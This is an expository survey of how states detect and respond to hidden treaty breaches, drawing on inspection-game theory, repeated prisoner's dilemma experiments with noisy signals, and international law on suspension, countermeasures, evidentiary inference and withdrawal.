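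In Park's numerical comparison of the two arrangements, the judge helps most when the evidence is already fairly accurate. Even then, countries without a judge need costly tariff wars to keep accusers honest, so they tolerate more cheating to avoid these wars. With a judge, they punish more often but more briefly, and hidden protection is lower. When the evidence is poor, the judge also has to rely on long punishments, and the gain from having one can be negligible.

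The WTO cannot force a country to follow its rulings. Park suggests that ignoring one might cause the system to collapse and return both countries to private punishment. That prospect would deter them if they were patient and did better with the judge than with private punishment. Getting evidence to the judge may be harder than getting countries to obey the ruling. Park notes that American officials often rely on companies that would be harmed by disclosing what they know. Foreign firms accused of selling too cheaply in the United States often withhold their cost data, even though this can lead to higher duties. An intelligence agency protecting a source has at least as strong a reason to withhold its evidence.

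Park also cites the WTO's regular reviews of members' trade policies as a source of public information. Dai is less optimistic about these reviews, which do not try to determine whether particular measures comply with the rules and have not produced accurate and complete information on compliance.

Governments sometimes retaliate before a judge has ruled. Kovenock and Thursby (1992), in *GATT, Dispute Settlement and Cooperation*, list ten cases of American trade retaliation between 1974 and 1989. In five of them, the United States retaliated without first filing a complaint under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. In four others, it filed a complaint but retaliated before the process had been successfully completed, in some cases after the European Community had blocked a panel's report. It waited for the report and agreed on the retaliation with the other side in only one case,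 a dispute over Japanese leather. Martin and Vergote cite later evidence that governments are less likely to take a case to the WTO when the industry concerned can retaliate directly through duties on cheap imports.

A legal agreement may still deter breaches that no judge ever hears about. In Kovenock and Thursby's model, a government that breaks an explicit agreement suffers a loss, which they call international obligation, whether or not anyone detects the breach. Even a small loss would weaken the temptation to cheat and could shorten the punishment needed to deter it. This loss is hard to measure. Governments brought more than two hundred disputes under GATT, and Kovenock and Thursby infer from this that governments take obligation seriously, but those disputes concerned conduct that somebody had noticed.

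### Victims as cheap monitors

Somebody also has to find the evidence. Dai compares monitoring treaties to how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress relies partly on citizens and interest groups to complain, rather than watching everything the agencies do. Victims of a treaty breach can likewise report it with little effort if they notice the harm and can tell who caused it.

Exporters shut out of a foreign market usually meet both conditions. Fishermen with falling catches know that something is wrong, but not necessarily which fleet is responsible. People harmed by damage to the ozone layer may not notice anything. Potential victims of a secret nuclear weapons programme usually cannot notice any effect from it unless the state tests a weapon. Dai argues that this is why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency,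 who routinely visit declared facilities, whereas trade agreements can rely on complaints.

Victims of human rights violations know what happened, but speaking out may bring more abuse from the violator. Outside organisations can help them. In 1987 two Nigerian lawyers founded a group whose staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons and documented the treatment of people held for long periods without trial. Their report drew in international organisations that could do more with the evidence. Environmental groups do similar work, but Dai notes that they choose which cases to pursue and often aim more for political influence than for a complete record.

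Victims' complaints can be false, because a company that is losing sales has a reason to blame foreign cheating even if its products are worse. If governments acted on every complaint, the false alarm rate would be high. Complaints are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than whom to punish.

### Inspecting at random

When a breach has no victims to report it, the parties may have to send inspectors, who cannot be everywhere at once. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s, initially for arms control, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) recount in *Inspection games*. A violator can cheat between visits if the schedule is predictable, so inspectors need to visit at random times.

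Suppose a state gains 1 from a breach if no inspector comes and loses 4 if one does. Complying earns it 0. With a 20 percent chance of inspection, a breach has an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.8, so the state is indifferent between breaching and complying. The inspector loses 1 by making a visit and 10 by missing a breach, while a breach that it finds does no further harm. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is at least 10 percent.

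If neither side can commit in advance, the state breaches 10 percent of the time and the inspector inspects 20 percent of the time. The state cannot always comply in equilibrium, because the inspector would then stop inspecting to save money, and the state would start breaching. The inspector loses 1 per period on average, the same as if it inspected every time.

The inspector does much better if it can bind itself to a random schedule. If it announces that it will visit slightly more than 20 percent of the time, the state's best choice is always to comply, and the inspector's average cost falls to just over 0.2. The mathematician Michael Maschler developed this idea in the 1960s, and Avenhaus and colleagues call it leadership. The inspector has to keep paying for visits even though it expects to find nothing. A treaty could help by requiring a public lottery that neither side can cancel.

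A limit on the number of visits can undo some of this benefit. Melvin Dresher, another early contributor, studied an inspector with fewer inspections than periods in which a breach could occur. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the state wants to breach once. If the inspector visits in the first period, the state can safely breach in the second. The inspector does best by visiting in the first period with a probability of one in six and otherwise saving the visit for the second. The state can still expect to gain one sixth of a point by cheating. An independent 20 percent chance of inspection in each period would remove that gain with only 0.4 visits on average, because the state could never be sure that the inspections had run out.

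Random inspection makes retaliation more accurate but does not replace it, because the penalty for a breach between states usually has to come from retaliation. The example assumes a penalty of 4. It also assumes that an inspection finds every breach and never accuses an innocent state, so the parties pay for visits instead of suffering mistaken suspensions. If inspectors found only half of the breaches, they would have to visit 40 percent of the time to deter them. If they found fewer than one in five, even constant inspection would not be enough.

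### When inspections reveal too much

A state that intends to comply may still have good reason to limit inspectors' access. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how well they are protected. A rival could use that information in an attack.

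The previous section's numbers show how this can rule out an agreement that both sides want. A detection rate of 0.35 was enough to deter cheating, but a rate of 0.1 was not, however long the punishment. Suppose the access needed for a rate of 0.35 would also make the host more vulnerable, lowering its payoff by 1 point per period. That loss would cancel the treaty's whole benefit, so the host would refuse. It might safely accept inspections with a detection rate of 0.1, but these would not deter its rival from cheating. The two sides would go on arming, even though both would prefer an agreement that they could check without exposing anything else.

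Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, and they draw part of their evidence from the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. Their argument also makes a refusal to admit inspectors harder to interpret, because a state with a secret programme will refuse, but an honest state with a weakness to hide may refuse too. Both can give the same explanation, and the other side may be unable to test it. It is therefore difficult to tell from the historical record how many agreements failed because an honest state feared exposing a weakness and how many failed because one side wanted to keep arming.

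The problem may be easier to solve for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses. Inspectors can count large missiles without learning much about how they work. But at a chemical plant or a data centre, a forbidden activity may use the same equipment as a permitted one, so inspectors may need to examine what the equipment is doing. The host then risks exposing commercial secrets as well as military ones.

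## Laboratory experiments on punishment under doubt

The models above show how severely parties would have to punish on unreliable evidence. To test whether people behave that way, economists have paid them to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they cannot be sure what the other player did. Two strangers play through computers for small sums, and after each round the computer decides at random whether the game continues. The chance of another round acts as the discount factor, because a threat to punish next round matters only if there is a next round.

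### Waiting for a second offence

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people at Harvard. In each round, a player could give up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and the game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one, so they could not tell accidental breaches from deliberate ones.

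When the benefit was 3 points, no equilibrium supported cooperation, and players cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time.

With these larger benefits, when one player defected for the first time after both had always cooperated, the other cooperated again about two times in three. In sessions where the computer never reversed a move, the other player did so only 42 percent of the time. Many players said they had taken the first defection for an error. Fudenberg and colleagues call letting a first defection pass "leniency" and returning to cooperation after punishing "forgiveness." Players forgave less readily, in 18 to 33 percent of the rounds when they could have.

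With a benefit of 8 points, a lenient player who punished only after two defections in a row could expect about 30 points per game, compared with 21 for one who always defected. Yet about 23 percent of players seem to have always defected. They may never have cooperated for long enough to learn that they would have earned more by doing so. A government convinced that a certain kind of treaty cannot work could make the same mistake by not trying one for long enough.

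A player who always waits for two defections in a row is also easy to exploit, because a partner can defect every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that some exploitative strategies would have earned slightly more than anything the players used, but hardly anyone tried them. A government with time to study its rival's habits might be more likely to find them. A later team replicated the study, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

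### Generous and contrite tit-for-tat

The best-known rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in Axelrod's early computer tournaments, but it works badly when players make errors. If two players both use it and one defects by accident, the partner defects in the next round, and they take turns punishing each other until another error breaks the pattern. In a very long game they cooperate only half the time, no matter how rare the errors are.

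A player using generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If 1 percent of moves go wrong and both players overlook one defection in ten, they cooperate about 92 percent of the time in the long run. If they overlook one in three, they cooperate about 97 percent of the time. But they also overlook some deliberate cheating.

Contrite tit-for-tat punishes every unprovoked defection, but a player who defected by accident accepts the punishment without hitting back. The partner defects once, and both then return to cooperation. This works only if the offender knows that it defected. If the partner punishes because its instruments gave a false alarm, the accused party sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Contrition therefore helps with accidental breaches that a government can detect in its own territory, while generosity also helps with false alarms.

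In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested both rules against the 63 programs from one of Axelrod's earlier tournaments, with errors in 1 percent of moves. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against these programs, which had not been designed to handle errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did better once the other programs had adapted to errors, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Tournament results depend on which programs take part, so they do not establish that one rule is best in general.

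Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, a rule that repeats the previous move after a high payoff and switches after a low one, and found it unreliable. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that any of their participants at Harvard used it, even in the sessions where it was an equilibrium.

### As the evidence gets worse

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, studied a game closer to Green and Porter's cartel. Their 240 participants, recruited at Ohio State University, earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator 15. In most sessions the game continued after each round with probability 0.9. In the noisy sessions, players could not see each other's choices. Both saw the same randomly varying number, which averaged 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one did and 16 if neither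 did.

The table gives players' earnings as a share of the possible gain from cooperation, so 0 percent means 16 points each and 100 percent means 25. The theoretical maximum is for symmetric equilibria.

| Typical size of the error (standard deviation) | Theoretical maximum | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 0% | 27% |

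Players fell short of the theoretical maximum when the evidence was good and exceeded it when the evidence was poor. They could exceed it because the theory assumes that people cooperate only when they would not gain by cheating, and many players cooperated anyway. The results with poor evidence do not show that punishment worked, since with the largest errors players did about as well as those who met a new partner every round and so could not retaliate.

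Cooperation started at nearly the same level in every version of the experiment. With practice, it rose in the versions where it could last according to the theory and fell in the others. By the last game, 85 percent of players opened by cooperating in the versions with no error or the two smaller errors, compared with 41 percent in the others. A treaty with a very weak signal might similarly work well for its first few years, before the parties learn how little they risk by cheating.

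Players also punished differently than the theory predicts. In the best symmetric equilibrium, players punish only after very low signals, and the punishment is permanent. Most players instead seem to have compared the latest signal with a single cutoff, defecting if it was lower and cooperating if it was higher. They would therefore resume cooperation after one good signal.

### When only one side sees the evidence

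In theory, private evidence makes cooperation harder. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette tested this with 206 people at New York University in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2015 working paper, final version published in 2019). Players could expect about 42 points each if both cooperated and 20 if neither did, while a lone defector got 50 and the partner 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. Some pairs saw each other's choices exactly. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time, visible either to both players or only to the player receiving them.

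In the last four games, players cooperated 46 percent of the time with exact information, 58 percent with shared signals and 46 percent with private signals. Private signals did not detectably reduce cooperation compared with exact information, and the difference between private and shared signals was not statistically significant.

Players punished less readily when their information was inexact. After cooperating and seeing a sign of defection, 41 percent cooperated again if the information was exact, 55 percent if the signal was shared and 47 percent if it was private. About a fifth of the players with private signals seem to have kept a running score, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, within limits, and defected only when the score fell below zero. This resembles the strategy of waiting for evidence to accumulate, though the players worked it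 out for themselves.

Some players may have punished on private evidence because they were unsure what kind of partner they had. About 27 percent of the players in this version seem to have always defected, so a bad signal was some evidence that the partner was one of them. A player who is sure that the partner means to cooperate should ignore a bad signal, because punishing will probably provoke retaliation. Governments are rarely as sure of one another as the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, so they may be more willing to act on private evidence than the theory suggests.

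These encouraging results come from fixed pairs. Aoyagi and colleagues also describe experiments by Duffy and Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 changed partners every round. In theory, the threat of defection spreading through the group can sustain cooperation, but in these experiments it did not. Reacting quickly may not help either. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people act as competing firms that saw only noisy prices, and varied how long the firms had to wait before changing output. Faster reactions lost their usual advantage when the information was noisy.

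### People retaliate more when the evidence is better

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found that people retaliate less strongly when signals are less reliable, although in theory they should retaliate more strongly.

The 108 participants were students at the University of Tokyo. Cooperating cost a player 10 points and gave the partner 55, so both earned 60 if they cooperated and 15 if neither did. A lone defector earned 70 and the partner 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 29/30. Each player saw a private signal of the partner's move, and everyone played some games in which the signal was correct 90 percent of the time and others in which it was correct 60 percent of the time.

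When signals are 90 percent accurate, defecting raises the chance of a bad signal from 10 to 90 percent. For generous tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, each player then needs to be only 24 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one. When signals are 60 percent accurate, defecting raises the chance of a bad signal only from 40 to 60 percent, and the necessary difference is 94 points.

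| Accuracy of the signal | Cooperation overall | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Difference | Difference in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 85% | 34% | 51 points | 24 points |
| 60% | 36% | 44% | 27% | 17 points | 94 points |

At these rates, a player who gained 10 points by defecting lost about 22 points in the next round through reduced cooperation when signals were accurate, but only about 2 when they were not. Retaliation was therefore about twice as strong as needed to deter defection when the evidence was good, and far too weak when it was poor. None of the players changed their behaviour between the two kinds of game in the way the theory predicted.

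Perhaps people want to be fairly sure of guilt before they punish, as a court would. Whatever the reason, better evidence seems to strengthen deterrence both by making cheating more likely to be detected and by making people more willing to respond when it is. The models include only the increase in detection, so they may underestimate the value of better verification.

Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of their participants used some form of generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes overlooks bad signals at random. Fudenberg and colleagues think that most of their lenient players were waiting for further defections before punishing. A player can safely defect once against someone known to wait, but not against someone who forgives at random. The findings may differ because signals were private in Kayaba's experiment, while both players could see the moves in Fudenberg's. Both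 teams also had to infer the players' rules from their choices, and their conclusions depend partly on which rules they considered.

### When punishment leaves the group worse off

The players discussed so far could punish only by withholding cooperation. In public-goods experiments, each member of a group can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. Members can then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they choose. When they know who contributed, the option to punish often raises contributions.

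In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave participants unreliable information about what others had done. Participants were still very willing to punish, even when they had no information at all. When the information was poor enough, punishment did not sustain high contributions, and groups ended up with less money than groups that could not punish.

In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) varied how much damage a punishment could do. With accurate information, groups earned more as the available punishment became more severe. With inaccurate information, an ordinary punishment reduced their earnings. A severe one increased cooperation enough to offset its cost, so groups earned about as much as they would have if they had been unable to punish.

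Suppose, for example, that each contribution increases the group's total earnings by 10 points. Two members each spend 2 points to take 6 from a third who appears not to have contributed. The group loses 16 points, so the punishment has to bring about at least two further contributions to make up for this loss. If the third member did contribute, the punishment may instead discourage that member from contributing again.

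Both here and in the Tokyo experiment, people did each other a great deal of harm that depended too little on what the other person had done. People here punished readily on bad information. The Tokyo players retaliated too little, but when signals were unreliable they defected more than half the time even after a good signal.

### Would states and companies behave the same way?

Fudenberg and colleagues also asked their participants to divide money with a stranger. Those who gave more were not more lenient in the main game, which suggests that the leniency came more from calculation than from kindness. Governments and companies could make the same calculation but might decide differently because of the stakes. At Harvard, ignoring a first defection cost a player 2 points, or about seven cents, whereas a state that overlooks the first sign of a secret weapon may not get another. Leniency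 seems more likely to carry over to breaches whose gains build up slowly, such as small hidden subsidies.

The Harvard players took an average of 1.3 seconds to choose. Governments may spend months on a suspected breach, so they have time to work out that a weak signal calls for a stronger response. They may still find it hard to act on that conclusion because they have to justify retaliation to allies, courts and voters, who may also want convincing proof.

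Experience may matter even more. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that the quality of the evidence made little difference until players had been through a couple of games with different partners. States that sign a new kind of treaty lack this experience, and they may never be able to start again with what they have learned. Companies in the same industry may learn faster if they deal with one another more often, but they may also discover sooner which promises nobody can check.

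The experimenters also told players how often errors occurred. Treaty parties usually have to estimate the false alarm and detection rates themselves, with few confirmed breaches to learn from. Two governments could therefore agree on what they saw and still disagree about whether it justified punishment.

The players in these experiments could not pay for an inspection, ask for an explanation or commission a better test. Governments and companies often can, so they do not have to choose immediately between ignoring a weak signal and punishing because of it. The Tokyo results suggest that they should usually pay for better evidence before threatening harsher punishment, since players with poor evidence retaliated too little to deter cheating, even when they had the means to do more.

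## What international law lets a suspicious party do

In the models above, an alarm is enough to start a punishment, but international law generally requires that the breach really happened. A government that suspends its obligations because of a false alarm may itself be in breach.

In Green and Porter's model, firms fight price wars even though they know that nobody cheated. States that enforced an ordinary treaty this way would break it every time they carried out their threat. They can draft a treaty that allows punishment without a breach, but otherwise they need an actual breach to do anything beyond mild pressure.

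States usually apply mild pressure through retorsion, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that helps codify international law, describes as unfriendly conduct that violates no obligation. A state may cut voluntary aid, restrict diplomatic contacts or impose some kinds of embargo without showing that anyone did anything wrong. But it can't withhold what it has promised, so a broad trade agreement leaves its parties with fewer options. A tariff increase that was merely unfriendly before the agreement would now breach it.

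### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets a party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it if the other party commits a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Even a small violation may therefore qualify if the provision is essential.

If one member of a treaty with many members breaches it, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A member that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament as the example. One state's secret emissions would rarely have such an effect, so a member of a climate treaty would find it harder to act alone.

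The Convention also requires a state to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait three months for objections. If the accused state objects, the two sides have to look for a peaceful settlement, and the accuser may have to choose between weakening its case and exposing a source. The wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency, which could matter if the violator is close to finishing a weapon.

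Under Article 60(5), a breach does not entitle other parties to suspend or terminate provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals against them. In a draft of its commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001) records that delegates at the Vienna conference added this exception by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions. A government therefore cannot respond to the secret abuse of prisoners by abandoning its own protections. This weakens deterrence little when the victims are the violator's own citizens, but a threat to mistreat enemy soldiers might deter the abuse of prisoners of war. The exception rules out that threat to protect people who had no part in the breach.

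### Breaking another promise in response

A state can also respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted because another state broke the law first. It might freeze the violator's assets or suspend its own obligations under a different treaty. This option is useful when the breached duty concerns how a state acts within its own borders, since breaching the same duty in return may be useless. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but are often relied on by courts and governments.

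A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state actually committed a wrong, and an honest belief that it did is not enough. The International Law Commission explains that a state relying on its own assessment does so "at its own risk" and may itself be responsible for a breach if it is mistaken. An arbitration tribunal remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation, but the Commission warns against reading this as permission to act on an unjustified belief. In that case, the tribunal had found that the other side was in breach.

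In that case, France had refused to let an American airline change to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this as proportionate, although the two restrictions were not equivalent. When Hungary broke a treaty on a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary was in breach, but found the diversion disproportionate.

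Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, which is harder to judge when the breach is hidden, because the injured state may have some evidence of a breach without knowing its scale. Evidence that a secret plant exists, for example, might not justify a response suited to a large arsenal. Countermeasures also must not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the safety of diplomats.

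The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires an injured state to demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures. The state can take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without the announcement or the offer. The warning gives an innocent state a chance to explain, but it also gives a guilty state time to move equipment or destroy records.

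Countermeasures differ from the punishments in the models because their purpose is to induce compliance, so they have to end if the violator stops and repairs the damage. In the worked example, deterrence required a loss nearly four times the gain from cheating. Reparation covers the harm from the detected breach, which may be much less than that. A state willing to stop and pay whenever it is caught might still profit from cheating.

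The injured state should also choose reversible measures where possible. The International Law Commission gives the example of suspending a duty to notify others of an activity, which is hard to reverse because a notice is useless once the activity has taken place. This could therefore do lasting damage to the information both sides rely on. A state also cannot suspend the clause that sends disputes to a court, because the court may need to decide whether the retaliation was lawful.

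The law is less clear when a breach injures no other state in particular, as when a government secretly mistreats its own citizens. Other parties may demand that the government stop. In 2001 the International Law Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures, and called state practice on the question "embryonic".

Special agreements can replace all these rules. WTO members, for example, need authorisation before they suspend trade concessions, so a suspicious government has to persuade a panel before it retaliates. This requirement should prevent some mistaken punishments, but it makes proof more important.

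### Proving what only the accused can see

The classic case on such proof is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. The British navy had checked the channel before and found no mines, but three weeks after the explosions it found a recently laid minefield.

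Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, which left port a few days before the explosions. Without deciding whether he was telling the truth, the judges found that his evidence did not prove those ships had laid mines off the Albanian coast. They wanted more certainty for such a serious charge.

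The judges then considered whether Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever had laid it. Albania's control of the territory made direct evidence hard for Britain to obtain, so they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt." That control did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof.

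Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it did not open an inquiry. The nearest mine was 500 metres from shore, and experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours. When the experts tested a small, blacked-out boat on a moonless night, they could see and hear it from an Albanian lookout point.

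The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and, by eleven votes to five, held it responsible for the explosions. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first one hit a mine, and nobody had warned the ships. Judge Zoričić was not convinced, because nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like at the time, and lookouts who saw the minelayers pass might not have realised what they were doing.

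Britain won without proving who laid the mines, because Albania had failed in its separate duty to warn ships about them. But the case depended on outsiders being able to test what Albanian guards would have seen from the coast. A suspicious government may have no comparable test for activity inside a closed laboratory.

Britain also broke the law while gathering evidence. It swept the channel in November against Albania's express wishes and took two of the mines away for examination. The judges unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. They rejected any right to enter another state's territory to secure evidence, reasoning that only the most powerful states could use it. Yet they relied on the sweep's findings, and Britain's only penalty was their declaration that it had acted unlawfully. A state that obtained good evidence from an unlawful search might therefore consider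 the search worthwhile.

Britain itself refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. Trade panels have claimed a broader power to draw an adverse inference, which means to conclude that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it.

In the WTO dispute Canada–Aircraft, Brazil accused a Canadian government lender of subsidising aircraft exports. The panel asked for the terms of one transaction and Canada refused. Canada argued that Brazil first had to make a basic case, and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate, although Canada had proposed most of those rules. In its 1999 report, the Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It found that Canada had a legal duty to provide the information, and that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a government refuses to do so.

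Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had found too little evidence of below-market terms to draw an adverse inference against Canada, and the Appellate Body declined to overrule it, though it remarked that it might well have decided differently. It explained that an adverse inference is a reasonable conclusion from all the facts, not a penalty for withholding information. Canada thus broke a duty to provide information and faced no obvious consequence.

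Brazil brought another case in 2001. Canada again resisted an early request for information, partly because much of it was commercially sensitive. In 2002 a panel found that some of the Canadian financing was a prohibited subsidy.

Adverse inferences about hidden breaches work best when honest parties rarely have a reason to stay silent. If innocent and guilty governments are equally likely to cite secrecy, a refusal to disclose information is not evidence of guilt. Good confidentiality rules give innocent governments less reason to refuse, which can strengthen the case against a government that still does.

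### Making refusal a breach

A treaty can avoid some of these problems by imposing procedural duties, such as declaring facilities, keeping records or admitting inspectors. If the host refuses to open a building to inspectors, the other parties can see the refusal. They then have to prove only that the treaty required the host to open the building, not that it contains a weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a strong version of this duty. A member can request a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see but may not simply refuse. Members can vote to block an abusive request.

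If a treaty requires parties to accept inspections, a refusal is a breach the accuser can prove, and it can come before a secret programme is complete. But the law may treat the refusal as a minor breach. If the treaty does not treat inspections as essential, the other parties may be unable to suspend it over a refusal, and proportionality may limit their countermeasures to something like refusing inspections themselves. Drafters can solve this by stating in the treaty that a refusal is a material breach and specifying the response.

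The subsidies agreement discussed in Canada–Aircraft also lets one member ask another about a subsidy, and requires an answer detailed enough for the first to assess whether the subsidy complies. In certain disputes about the effects of subsidies, panels should draw adverse inferences under the agreement if a party does not cooperate, which is firmer than leaving the decision entirely to them.

A violator can still lie in a declaration, and a careful lie is as hard to detect as the original breach. It can also delay, admit inspectors to the wrong building or claim that everything important is confidential. In 1993, North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected sites, saying they were military. The accuser can also abuse inspections by requesting them to learn about a rival's defences. Missed reports are especially weak evidence of cheating, as experience with the Montreal Protocol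 showed.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser without proving the accusation wrong. Routine or random inspections avoid this problem because they do not require an accusation.

### Compensation without a breach

Trade law sometimes allows a complaint even if nobody broke a rule. WTO members can seek redress for "other nullification or impairment of benefits," a phrase the International Law Commission quotes from the dispute rules. In a non-violation complaint, a government argues that another's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement.

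Chile brought an early complaint of this kind against Australia. When Australia promised not to raise its tariff on a Chilean fertiliser, it was subsidising both that product and a rival. It later dropped only the subsidy on the Chilean product. In 1950 a working party found no breach of the rules, but agreed that Chile had lost an advantage it could reasonably have expected to keep.

The remedy is milder than for a breach. The losing government does not have to withdraw its measure, but it should agree on an adjustment, which may include compensation such as lower tariffs on other goods. A mistaken ruling therefore does less harm to an innocent government, and a government that cares about its reputation may settle more readily if nobody accuses it of cheating.

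This kind of complaint does not require proof of illegality, but the complaining government still has to identify a measure and show that it caused the loss. The complaint is therefore little help if the measure is secret. In 1998 a WTO panel rejected a US complaint that Japanese measures were keeping foreign photographic film out of the market. The United States had not met these requirements. Kodak's weak sales in Japan were consistent with hidden protection, but they could have had other causes.

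Another treaty could go further and require compensation whenever an agreed indicator passed a set threshold. This would resemble the Gephardt amendment and carry the same risk of choosing a weak signal. Governments could also use the complaint to attack ordinary domestic policies that disappoint their exporters. It is also hard to see what would compensate a state for a rival's secret weapon, because money or lower tariffs would not restore its security.

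### Leaving on a declaration

Arms control treaties often let a party leave without proving a breach. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events, but it makes the decision itself, so it can justify leaving with evidence too weak to prove a breach in court.

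The clause also makes states more willing to join. A government that fears being trapped in a treaty while its rival cheats can accept weaker inspections if it knows it can leave. As a threat, however, withdrawal resembles the permanent punishment in the earlier table, and one false alarm can end the whole agreement, even with members that nobody suspects.

Since the state judges its own interests, it can leave for almost any reason. In 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against missiles from other countries and from terrorists. It did not accuse Russia of a breach. A violator can also use the clause, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the dispute over inspections. The United States left the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating,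 so a government may use the clause even when it believes it has proof.

A clause allowing temporary suspension would be less drastic. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* leaves room for a treaty's own provisions on breach, and states can also agree to suspend a treaty in other circumstances. They could, for instance, define an alarm that triggers a three-year suspension, after which the treaty's obligations resume automatically. Suspending after a false alarm would then be lawful, because the right to suspend would depend on the alarm and not on a breach. This is the closest legal equivalent of Green and Porter's trigger strategy. A party that wanted a break from the treaty might manipulate the alarm, so the others would need to be able to check the alarm.

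### A suspicion at 60 per cent

Suppose state A believes, from an informant's report and some unexplained electricity use, that there is a 60 per cent chance that state B has a secret weapons plant. Both belong to a treaty that bans the weapon, allows inspections on request and has a three-month withdrawal clause.

| Route | What A needs | What A can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No breach | Withhold aid or contacts that it never promised |
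| Suspension under Article 60 | A material breach | Notify the parties and give reasons, but probably fail to prove its claim if B objects |
| Countermeasures | An actual prior wrong | Demand compliance, or retaliate with a 40 per cent chance of acting unlawfully |
| Procedural duty | A request that B must accept | Request an inspection and treat a refusal as a breach |
| Non-violation complaint | A treaty that allows one, an identifiable measure and a lost benefit | Nothing under this treaty |
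| Withdrawal | Its own judgement that its supreme interests are in danger | Give notice and leave after three months |

A court would not convert "no room for reasonable doubt" into a percentage, but 60 per cent is clearly too low. One more independent sign that is seven times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent, like the alarm in the earlier example, would raise A's confidence to about 91 per cent, and a second would raise it to about 99 per cent. Both signs would have to be independent of the first informant, which is hard to achieve if they come from the same intelligence service.

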